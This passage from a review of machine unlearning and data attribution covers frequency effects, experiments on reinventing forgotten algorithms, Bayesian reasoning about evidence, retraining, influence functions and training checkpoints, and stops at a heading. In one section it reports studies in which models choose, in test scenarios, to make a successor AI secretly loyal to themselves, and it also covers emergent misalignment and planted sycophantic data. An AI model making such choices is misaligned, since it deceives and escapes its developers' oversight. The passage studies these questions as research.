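How often a fact appeared in training also affects how easily damage removes it. Bullinaria notes that networks learn frequent words faster, and that words learned quickly and well survive more damage. Irregular words tend to be common, so an apparent effect of regularity may be an effect of frequency. He found that damage spread over an entire network could produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

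Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequency also makes knowledge harder to unlearn. They invented 10,000 people and trained small language models on their biographies, giving one group ten times as many biographies per person as another. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one attribute, such as each person's employer.

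After gradient ascent, the smallest model's scores on questions about employers fell below 20 percent for both groups, so by this measure it had forgotten both equally well. But when the researchers gave it the beginning of a biography and had it fill in the employer, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the other. The larger models retained even more of this ability while failing the questions.

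Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in those data. The frequent facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones, and the model forgot the rare ones faster and more thoroughly.

Unequal forgetting can hide a double dissociation. Suppose the facts in the travel guides are so common that the usual number of unlearning steps barely affects them, and the copy that unlearned the guides scores 79 percent on fractions and 76 percent on maps. The copy that unlearned the cookery books still scores 40 and 75 percent. It is now worse on both tests, so a difference in overall damage can explain the results. The travel guides may contribute as much to the model's knowledge of maps as before, but the procedure no longer reveals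 it.

More steps on the travel guides might solve this, but they would also do more nonspecific damage, which brings back the problem of matching doses. Choosing facts that appeared equally often in training would avoid some of this difficulty, but researchers would need access to the training data. Even then, they would need to test the knowledge in more than one way, as in the biography experiment.

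## Can models reinvent algorithms they were made to forget?

Researchers can also use unlearning to test whether a model can work out an answer or only remembers it. A language model that writes a good program for finding the shortest route through a network may have worked out the method, or it may be recalling the standard solution, which it has read many times. Robert Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a known result and then asking it to derive the result again. This is another question about the retraining reference, namely whether a model that had never seen the result could produce it.

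Yang proposes first choosing a theorem or algorithm and listing its forget-closure, which is the result and everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, proofs, code, intermediate lemmas and indirect chains of reasoning. The researcher makes the model unlearn all of this and checks that reworded prompts or brief retraining don't bring any of it back. The model then gets some permitted axioms and tools and tries to derive the result in a form that a computer can check, such as a formal proof or a program that has to pass hidden tests. Yang suggests a pilot with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which searches a text for a given word without repeating comparisons it has already made. The paper contains no experiments.

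Yang would take success as evidence that the model can generate knowledge, and failure as a sign that it depends on stored fragments. The inference from failure is weaker, because a model may also fail if unlearning has damaged it or taught it to avoid the subject.

### How much the model has to forget

A derivation is a chain of reasoning that leads to the result. A researcher who removes every such chain leaves the model with nothing to derive the result from, but removing too few may leave the model one easy step from the answer.

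Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a definition that makes the problem precise. Suppose a model knows that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. By their rules of family relationships, it follows that Wyatt is Camila's child, so making the model forget only this last fact achieves little. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $U$ the facts it unlearns and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules of inference, and let $\Omega$ stand for everything that follows from the remaining facts. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

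$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

This is a sensible goal for protecting someone's privacy, but it would ruin Yang's test, because no one can derive a result that doesn't follow from what they still know. The result must remain derivable, but only with real work, and no definition specifies how much work is enough.

There is also no single correct set of facts to remove. In the example, removing either of the two supporting facts is enough. Wu and colleagues invented a family network of 100 people and found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of its facts. Two researchers testing the same algorithm could likewise remove different lemmas, and the model might succeed in one experiment and fail in the other.

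Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured what a wide closure can cost. For each model, they chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that it could also infer from other facts. For example, it can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from who their parents are. They then unlearned the target facts alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they had found, or the targets with a minimum cut, the least costly selection of supporting facts that breaks every known chain. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on Gemma-4-31B:

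| Facts unlearned | Weakening of supporting chains (0 to 1) | Nearby facts answered as before (%) | Reasoning benchmark (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 88.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.8 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 90.5 | 69.8 | 75.6 |

Unlearning all the supporting facts broke every chain but also destroyed the model's performance on the reasoning benchmark. A model that damaged could not reinvent anything, and the damage would not have shown in its MMLU score. The effect was much milder in another model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 87.4 percent on reasoning with all the supporting facts unlearned and 89.4 percent with only the targets unlearned. The minimum cut is a good compromise for privacy, but a test of reinvention must leave at least one chain intact.

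### Twenty algorithms and three models

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned Yang's idea into an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's for finding greatest common divisors, Dijkstra's for finding shortest paths and Strassen's for multiplying matrices. They used three models with between 4 and 12 billion weights: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B reason at length before they answer.

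For each algorithm, the researchers built a narrow forget set of 40 to 60 questions about the concept, such as how to solve the shortest path problem. They left out the programming tasks they planned to use later. In the first of two unlearning stages, they took a separate set of questions, replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, collected the model's replies to the made-up name, and then put the real name back. Training on about 3,000 of these examples taught the model to respond as if the algorithm were unfamiliar.

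The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and another language model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The researchers started the model's answers with words such as "Okay, I remember it" so that it wouldn't just learn to begin with a refusal. They also trained it on general mathematics and programming examples as a retain set.

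They did this once for each combination of algorithm and model, which produced 60 unlearned models. On new questions about the forgotten algorithm, an average of 96 percent of answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed no knowledge of it, compared with 94 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90 percent for Gemma.

Each unlearned model then had to invent an algorithm that solved a programming problem within a time limit meant to exclude slower methods. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds to improve its program. After each failed submission, a second copy of the model explained what was wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the high-level hint suggested always choosing the unvisited point that seems closest to the start, and the step-by-step hint described the whole procedure in words.

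The researchers also read every program that passed the tests, since these can miss flaws. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a list, using very little memory. Gemma submitted a program that checked up to 64 items chosen by a fixed formula. It passed the tests, but the researchers did not count it because someone could construct a list on which it fails.

The table shows the average percentage of successful trials over the 20 algorithms:

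| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, none of the three models ever recovered KMP, the algorithm Yang had suggested, or eight of the others. These nine tended to be the harder ones. Luogu, a Chinese programming site, rates the difficulty of problems that call for 18 of the 20 algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with easier problems and none of the six with harder ones.

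Some failures can't be attributed to unlearning because the original model failed too. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never solved the Strassen task without hints before unlearning, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved three of the nine tasks. But Gemma solved the Strassen task in 61 percent of trials before unlearning, so its complete failure afterward needs an explanation.

### What the hints control for

An unlearned model might fail because it can no longer write the program, whether or not it could have had the idea. The step-by-step hint supplies the idea, so it tests whether the model can still do the rest. The table compares success with this hint for the nine algorithms that no model recovered without one:

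| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original (%) | Unlearned (%) | Gemma-4-12B, original (%) | Unlearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore majority vote | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform | 96.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Pollard's rho | 63.3 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| Strassen | 38.3 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 88.3 |
| KMP | 100.0 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Hungarian | 1.6 | 24.2 | 78.9 | 17.2 |
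| Manacher | 99.2 | 31.2 | 93.8 | 15.6 |
| Stoer–Wagner | 75.8 | 22.7 | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Hierholzer | 50.0 | 4.7 | 71.1 | 13.3 |

The average recovery rates obscure a difference between the algorithms. For the majority vote, the unlearned models followed the instructions as well as the originals did, so they had kept the necessary programming skills. Without the hint, they either did not come up with the idea or did not pursue it. For Manacher, Stoer–Wagner and Hierholzer, both unlearned models did far worse than the originals even with exact instructions. Their failure to reinvent these algorithms is poor evidence about their ability to invent, since they usually could not carry out the algorithms either.

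The researchers also tested the unlearned models on general programming and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's scores fell from 55.2 to 49.6 percent on programming and from 81.3 to 77.1 percent on mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores changed little, from 35.1 to 36.3 percent on programming and from 47.4 to 44.4 percent on mathematics. Gemma's scores fell from 71.8 to 65.8 percent on programming and from 82.2 to 68.0 percent on mathematics, so unlearning substantially damaged abilities it did not target.

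The damage to Gemma also varied with the algorithm it had unlearned. Its mathematics score averaged about 72 percent after it unlearned one of the 11 algorithms that at least one model recovered, but about 64 percent after it unlearned one of the nine that no model recovered. After it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which restores a scrambled text, the score was 46 percent. So damage may explain some of Gemma's failures. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the two averages were almost the same, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its failures.

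### Blocking the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. While the model was writing, they set the probability of tokens that begin an algorithm's name to zero. They collected these tokens by letting the model attempt the tasks, finding the names it used, blocking them and trying again. Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept producing new misspellings of "Dijkstra" and the names of related algorithms, so the list of blocked tokens for that task grew to 42.

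This lowered the average success rate, without hints, in all four of the reasoning models they tested:

| Model | Original (%) | Names blocked (%) | Unlearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 57.9 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 48.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8 | 75.9 | not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6 | 77.8 | not tested |

Everything the models had learned about the algorithms was still in their weights, so missing knowledge can't explain these drops. The researchers think the name works as a retrieval cue, so writing "Stoer–Wagner" makes it easier for a model to continue with that algorithm's steps. When they blocked the name, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success on the Stoer–Wagner task fell from 69.5 percent to zero. In one trial, it tried a simpler method that solves a different problem. It still succeeded every time on the Euclid task.

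Some of the drop could come from blocking tokens that the models need for other purposes. The Dijkstra list includes "D", "Short" and "Success", and blocking names lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points on the programming benchmark and 6.0 on the mathematics one. But the size of the list does not explain the whole drop, because success on Hierholzer's algorithm fell from 42.2 to 4.7 percent on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with only 11 tokens blocked. Blocking the names of irrelevant algorithms during the same tasks would show how much of the effect is specific to the right name.

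For Gemma-4-12B, blocking names caused a drop of 31 points and unlearning caused a drop of 45, so much of the effect of unlearning could be suppression. That explanation doesn't fit every case. With names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still succeeded in 96 percent of trials on the majority vote and 99 percent on KMP, but it never succeeded on either after unlearning.

Both interventions suggest that these models normally solve classic programming problems by recognising them. If so, high scores on such problems are weak evidence that a model could have found the solutions itself. A model may still have that ability without using it, because it can recall the solution instead.

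### Is recovery an upper bound on reinvention?

Zhao and colleagues treat an unlearned model's recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often a model that had never seen the algorithm could invent it. Unlearning rarely removes all knowledge of the algorithm, and whatever remains can only help the model recover it. They conclude that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms.

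Leftover knowledge is only one part of the method error, however. Write $R$ for the success rate of a model that never saw the algorithm, $K$ for the help from leftover knowledge, $A$ for the harm from learned avoidance and $D$ for the harm from damage. The observed rate is then

$$R_{\text{observed}} = R + K - A - D$$

The observed success rate is an upper bound on the rate for a model that had never seen the algorithm only if leftover knowledge adds at least as much as avoidance and damage together take away. For example, if a model that had never seen the algorithm would succeed in 20 percent of trials, leftover knowledge adds 10 percentage points, and avoidance and damage together take away 25, the observed rate is 5 percent, a quarter of the true rate.

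There is good evidence that unlearning left some knowledge behind. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models, and 28 percent of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers showed some knowledge of it. That model's success in 56 percent of trials on the Dijkstra task probably came partly from memory. The models had also kept Prim's algorithm, which connects a network using the lowest total edge weight and works in almost the same way as Dijkstra's. Gemma's success rate on the Dijkstra task rose from 52 to 88 percent after unlearning. Forgetting the algorithm should not help, so the extra training must have changed something else as well.

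Avoidance is the more serious threat to the argument. During unlearning, the judge had instructions to give no reward to an answer that correctly described how the algorithm works, even if the answer didn't name the algorithm and presented it as a new derivation. The training therefore punished the model for doing what it later had to do in the experiment. For Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer also got no reward if it mentioned that a priority queue (a list that always delivers its smallest item first) can solve shortest path problems. In one failed trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking came up with essentially the right idea, using a priority queue to process points in order of their current distance, but rejected it as belonging to Prim's algorithm and submitted a method that was too slow. The rejection could be learned avoidance or an ordinary mistake.

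Some results suggest that avoidance was limited. The training questions were about concepts and the later tasks required programs, so the habit of avoidance may not have carried over fully. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also recovered Huffman coding, a way of compressing data, in 94 percent of trials, although training had also penalized it for describing that algorithm.

Hints cannot show whether a model fails to reinvent an algorithm because the algorithm is hard to discover or because the model has learned to avoid it. A model that has learned not to bring up an idea may still use it when the prompt supplies it. The majority vote algorithm, for example, stores one candidate and one count. It raises the count when the next item matches the candidate, lowers it when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate when the count reaches zero. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this method in 128 trials without a hint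 or in 128 with the high-level hint, but succeeded every time with full instructions. Either explanation could account for these results.

One could measure avoidance and damage with new problems that the model can sometimes solve but whose solutions it has never seen. The same unlearning procedure would be applied to questions about one of these solutions. If the model then became worse at finding that solution, lost knowledge could not explain the drop, because the model had never seen the solution before.

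The recovery rate also depends on the feedback the model gets. Without feedback on its failed programs, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of trials, because it tended to write less with each round and then give up. Its own feedback raised this to 30.1 percent, and feedback from the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it to 36.6 percent. It recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three cases, so feedback helped it succeed more often but not on new algorithms.

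With no successes in 128 independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 2 percent. That figure applies only to the one unlearned model, since the researchers did not repeat the unlearning to measure how much the results vary. They acknowledge that an unlearned model may differ from one trained without the algorithm, and that larger models may behave differently. The nine failures are reasonable evidence that the algorithms were hard for these small models to reinvent after this procedure, but they don't establish that models in general could not have invented them.

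### Testing invention without forgetting

Another way to keep a model from remembering something is never to teach it. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on historical texts up to 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained on English texts published before 1930. It also notes that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work. A date cutoff amounts to a very wide forget-closure. These models can't be recalling Strassen's algorithm, which dates from 1969, but they have also never seen a computer program, so they could hardly attempt the programming tasks.

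Open problems avoid this difficulty, because there is no published answer to remember and the model can keep everything else it knows. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two famous problems, based on a discovery by Anthropic's model Claude. One problem is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, one of the 20 that Zhao and colleagues tested, solves this problem. For $n$ points, the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$. Decades of work had produced only smaller improvements than the new algorithm, which lowers the exponent to 2.9995. The other problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and its exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992.

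An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It found the central algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. The algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method published in 1982, and the step from there to the two problems uses reductions other researchers had already worked out. Claude could therefore use the published method and reductions but not the result, which is the situation Yang wanted to create by unlearning.

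This is direct evidence that a language model can generate an important algorithm, and the failures of much smaller models after unlearning don't weaken it. But it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. A model may fail on an open problem because the problem is too hard or has no solution of the kind attempted. Forgetting experiments remain useful for comparing how much different models rely on recall, because classic algorithms are known to exist and researchers can give many models the same task hundreds of times.

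## When a change after unlearning is evidence about data origins

Suppose a model gets worse at fractions after unlearning a set of cookery books. The drop is evidence that the model learned fractions from the recipes to the extent that such a drop is more likely if it did than if it did not. A result that fits a claim is no evidence for it if it fits the alternatives equally well.

Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let $C$ be the claim that the recipes taught the model fractions, $\neg C$ the possibility that they did not, and $R$ the result of the experiment:

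$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\neg C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds on the claim after the experiment, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the odds don't change, however large the drop is.

In an invented example, a researcher initially gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the recipes were the source. She thinks a drop has a probability of 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, since gradient ascent often does general damage. The ratio of these two probabilities is only 1.17, so seeing a drop raises the probability of the claim to about 0.33.

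She then unlearns a series of matched control forget sets and finds that unlearning the recipes caused a larger drop than nearly all of them. Suppose a drop that stands out like this has a probability of 0.7 if the recipes were the source but only 0.05 if they were not. The ratio is now 14, and the probability of the claim rises to about 0.86. The controls strengthen the evidence even if the model's score is the same, because they leave fewer other explanations for the drop.

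### Where the probabilities could come from

The control runs can be used to estimate how often unlearning irrelevant data causes such a drop. If none of the $n$ controls causes as large a drop as the recipes do, a cautious estimate is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.05 for nineteen controls. With only four controls, the estimate would be 0.2, and the probability in the example would rise only to 0.6.

Retraining studies use similar controls. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares removing supposedly influential examples with removing random ones, using a different random order of the training data for each seed. The spread of results from the random removals shows how much a model changes when the missing examples have no special connection to the behaviour.

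The estimate must account for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Zhao and colleagues unlearned 48 datasets and tested 31 benchmarks, which gives 1,488 combinations. If irrelevant data produced a striking drop 5 percent of the time, about 74 combinations would show one by chance. A drop that researchers predicted is therefore better evidence than an equally large one they picked out of a large table of results.

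To estimate how often unlearning reveals a true source, researchers need cases where they know the source, which they can create by planting data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test that mixed 900 ordinary conversations with 100 sycophantic examples about business. Filtering the mixture using forecasts of misalignment reduced the misalignment caused by training on it by 26 percent in one model and 59 percent in another, while discarding a random half of the data did not help. An unlearning study could plant data in many small models, unlearn that data and count how often the planted behaviour declines. That count might be too high for ordinary pretraining data, because facts taught in a short extra phase seem easier to remove.

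The probabilities also depend on which claim about origins is being tested. Suppose unlearning newly written recipes, which can't have taught the model anything, causes the same striking drop in 60 percent of runs. Then even if the original cookery books didn't teach the model fractions, the probability of a drop is closer to 0.6 than to 0.05, so the drop is hardly evidence that they did. It may still be good evidence that the model uses knowledge of recipes when it works with fractions.

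### What each pattern of results supports

The table applies this reasoning to six common results. The content claim is that the behaviour depends on certain content. The group claim is that the behaviour would be absent without a certain group of data, and the document claim is that particular documents caused it. The target is the behaviour under study, and the control behaviours are unrelated abilities of similar difficulty.

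| Result | Verdict | Origin claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Target and control behaviours all fall | General damage is enough to explain it | None |
| Only the target falls, in many wordings and by more than after control forget sets | The effect is specific | Content claim, and the group claim slightly |
| The target falls only on the wording used in unlearning | The procedure blocked certain phrases | None |
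| The target falls, then returns after unrelated training | The model had not lost the ability | Content claim, if the drop was specific |
| Nothing changes | Open, unless the method has worked in comparable known cases | None; weak evidence against the content claim if it has |
| The target gets stronger | The data may have held it back, or the procedure changed something else | None as a source |

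No result in the table supports the document claim, because other texts with the same content could have produced the same result. A properly crossed double dissociation strengthens the second verdict by ruling out a single kind of general damage as the explanation, but it doesn't identify the documents either.

Under the first verdict, the recipes may well have taught the model fractions, but the experiment was too destructive to show whether they did. In the last case, where the score rises, a researcher needs controls as much as when it falls. Gemma did better on the Dijkstra task after unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, though knowing the algorithm is very unlikely to have hurt its performance. If unlearning control forget sets does not raise the score, it becomes more plausible that the forgotten data had been interfering with the task.

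### When nothing changes

A null result also has a likelihood ratio. In the invented example, unlearning the recipes produces a striking drop 70 percent of the time if they are the source and 5 percent of the time if they are not. There is therefore no such drop 30 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent of the time in the second, so a null result lowers the probability of the claim from 0.3 to about 0.12. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the 70 percent figure. If the method detects only 20 percent of true sources, the probability falls only to 0.27.

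Researchers who report a null result should therefore show that the same procedure, at the same dose, detects a planted source of about the same strength. They should also say how large an effect they could have missed.

A null result for one behaviour may not hold for a similar one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial tasks in which researchers controlled the share of misaligned examples in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on misaligned examples of a single task and measured how far the misbehaviour spread. The pretraining share made little difference when the task was easy, but when it was hard, the misbehaviour seemed to spread only if the models had seen misaligned examples in pretraining.

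### Retraining without the data

The most direct independent check is to train a smaller model without the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether text about AI makes models behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human minds. This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other text to keep the total the same.

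They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The model trained on all the data chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the model trained on filtered data. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40 and 22 percent.

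This is good evidence for the group claim, where the group is text about AI in general. It does not show that stories about evil machines in particular caused the behaviour, since the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model had probably seen little about the considerations that make misaligned actions tempting. They trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

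*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same models on narrowly harmful examples made every version broadly misaligned, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand. None of the pretraining changes prevented this, but the result doesn't show whether they made the misalignment milder. A model can also acquire a tendency from fine-tuning that it would have acquired in other ways.

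#### Filters that remove too little or too much

Filtering rarely removes exactly the intended data. *DETER* (2026) describes a classifier for medical documents that would leave 15 percent of them in the corpus at the setting that best balances its errors. Even a few such documents can quickly improve a model's predictions of medical text. A retrained model may therefore keep an ability because the filter missed some of the data, which makes the data look less important than they were. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can also learn from short stretches within documents. Removing whole documents to eliminate those stretches also removes a lot of unrelated text, which may itself change the model's behaviour.

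Facts are particularly hard to isolate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with and without sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was too common. For models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but it also got some right that the full model got wrong. A model trained without sentences about Warsaw, for instance, might stop giving Warsaw instead of Prague as the Czech capital.

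Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found a larger effect by focusing on when a model learns a fact. Starting from checkpoints of OLMo 2, they edited the next stretch of training data and repeated that part of the training. When they replaced documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either part, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results.

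The second intervention was imprecise because it replaced between 17 and 44 percent of the documents. Still, it suggests that documents that don't explicitly state a fact help models learn it. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating the same training on the same data gave slightly different results, so they ran each of these conditions five times. The method takes far less compute than full retraining, but it covers only a few hundred steps, and the model keeps whatever it had learned before them.

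#### What a perfect filter would leave

Even when a feature is completely removed from the training data, it can still influence a model's predictions through related features. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025) give an example in *CAFÉ* of a model that uses data including a borrower's location and commuting distance to predict whether the borrower will default. If developers retrain it without the location column, its prediction still changes when the borrower moves, because the commute changes too. They call for tests that follow such indirect effects instead of only checking whether the model uses the removed column.

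Reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter exist only because of the novels, so retraining a model without the novels measures what it learned from copies of them, but not their influence through those other texts.

### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without any retraining. They approximate how the loss on a test text $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly less:

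$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The simplest approximation ignores the curvature, which reduces the formula to the dot product of the two gradients. A small step of gradient ascent measures almost the same thing, so agreement between an unlearning experiment and this kind of influence estimate adds little evidence.

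Gradient ascent and influence functions can disagree without either being wrong. Gradient ascent resembles a series of single updates, whereas influence functions are meant to capture how the model readjusts fully to a tiny change in a training example's weight. Li and colleagues studied a clothing classifier for which they could calculate both the effect of a single update and the effect of full readjustment. The rankings of training examples by these two effects were nearly unrelated.

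Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods on facts that retraining had shown their models learned from the removed sentences. For each fact, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. The best result was 35 percent for one corpus and 26 percent for Wikipedia, which is far above chance for a pool of more than five million sentences. For Wikipedia, most of the top-ranked sentences from one of the better methods mentioned only one part. These are not necessarily mistakes, given what Nadkarni and colleagues found about such documents.

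The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", they reached only 30 percent, while a simple keyword search reached 100 percent. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

A high influence score may also fail to predict the effect of changing the data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning examples that influence whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5 percent of the data and retrained four models with those examples deleted or counted double. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Varying the examples' weight did not produce a consistent dose-response curve either. Influence scores estimate the effect of very small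 changes in weight, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole set.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting texts in a corpus make attribution less accurate, and web-scale training data contain many of both. Because attribution methods often disagree, researchers should choose one before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could otherwise keep trying methods until one supports the desired claim.

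### Adding the data to a model that lacks them

If a model acquires a behaviour when it trains on certain data, those data can produce it. Nadkarni and colleagues tested this by moving documents that mentioned both parts of a fact to an earlier point in OLMo 2's training. The model then learned more of those facts early, though not all of them.

Such experiments can't show that another model acquired the behaviour in the same way. They may also use an unrealistic number of examples. Tice and colleagues had other language models write documents in which AIs behaved badly, with an average of 2,780 documents for each scenario in one set of test questions. Adding these documents to the ordinary training data raised the rate of misaligned choices on those questions from 45 to 51 percent. On questions without matching documents, the rate stayed at 40 percent. After the usual assistant training,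 the model trained on the extra documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained without them.

Removing text about AI had a broad effect, while adding text about misaligned AI had a narrow one that did not last. These results are compatible because the experiments changed different texts and started from different amounts of them. A model already trained on a lot of text about dangerous AI may change little when trained on more. The stronger test is to add the data to a model that has not been trained on anything similar, and compare it with a model given the same amount of irrelevant text.

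Tice and colleagues found that their documents changed the models more when added near the end of pretraining, so a late addition can exaggerate what the same text contributes when it is spread throughout training. In their most successful intervention, Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in influential examples with refusals, and the models then refused more often. The rewritten examples clearly could change the behaviour, but the originals may have had little to do with the models' earlier behaviour.

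### What checkpoints can show about timing

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints from throughout a model's training. If a behaviour was present before the model was trained on certain data, those data can't have been its first source. If it appears soon afterwards, the data are a plausible source, though other things may have changed at the same time. Later training can also make content from earlier training accessible, as when models reproduced email addresses only after training on similar names.

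Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied 66 pretraining checkpoints from two small models, Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B, to find out where language models' statements about their own consciousness come from. She also examined OLMo 2 after three stages of post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage trains the model on example dialogues, the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

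She also searched four collections of training text for typical phrases. "As an AI language model" never appeared in the 383 billion tokens used to train Pythia. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus similar to the one used to pretrain OLMo 2, but 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues, which contained it about 1,700 times in all.

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the standard denials during pretraining, because its corpus included conversations with chatbots. It did not. She had the models complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" with one of six words. From the first billion tokens to the four-trillionth, the probability of "feelings" was never much above 2 percent. It then jumped after training on the example dialogues:

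| OLMo 2 1B | Pretrained model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" (%) | 0.1 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Plain questions answered with a denial (%) | 41.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Plain questions answered with an affirmation (%) | 30.0 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |

The plain questions covered ten subjects, such as whether the model was conscious or had preferences. A response counted as a denial if it matched certain word patterns, so the pretrained model's high denial rate partly reflects how common words like "no" are.

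The failed prediction is strong evidence about where the completion came from. A flat line over four trillion tokens would be surprising if ordinary pretraining had taught the model this phrase, but expected if the example dialogues had. Affirmations in answer to plain questions, however, became much rarer only with preference training, so the model's statements about itself have no single origin.

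#### What the chat format changes

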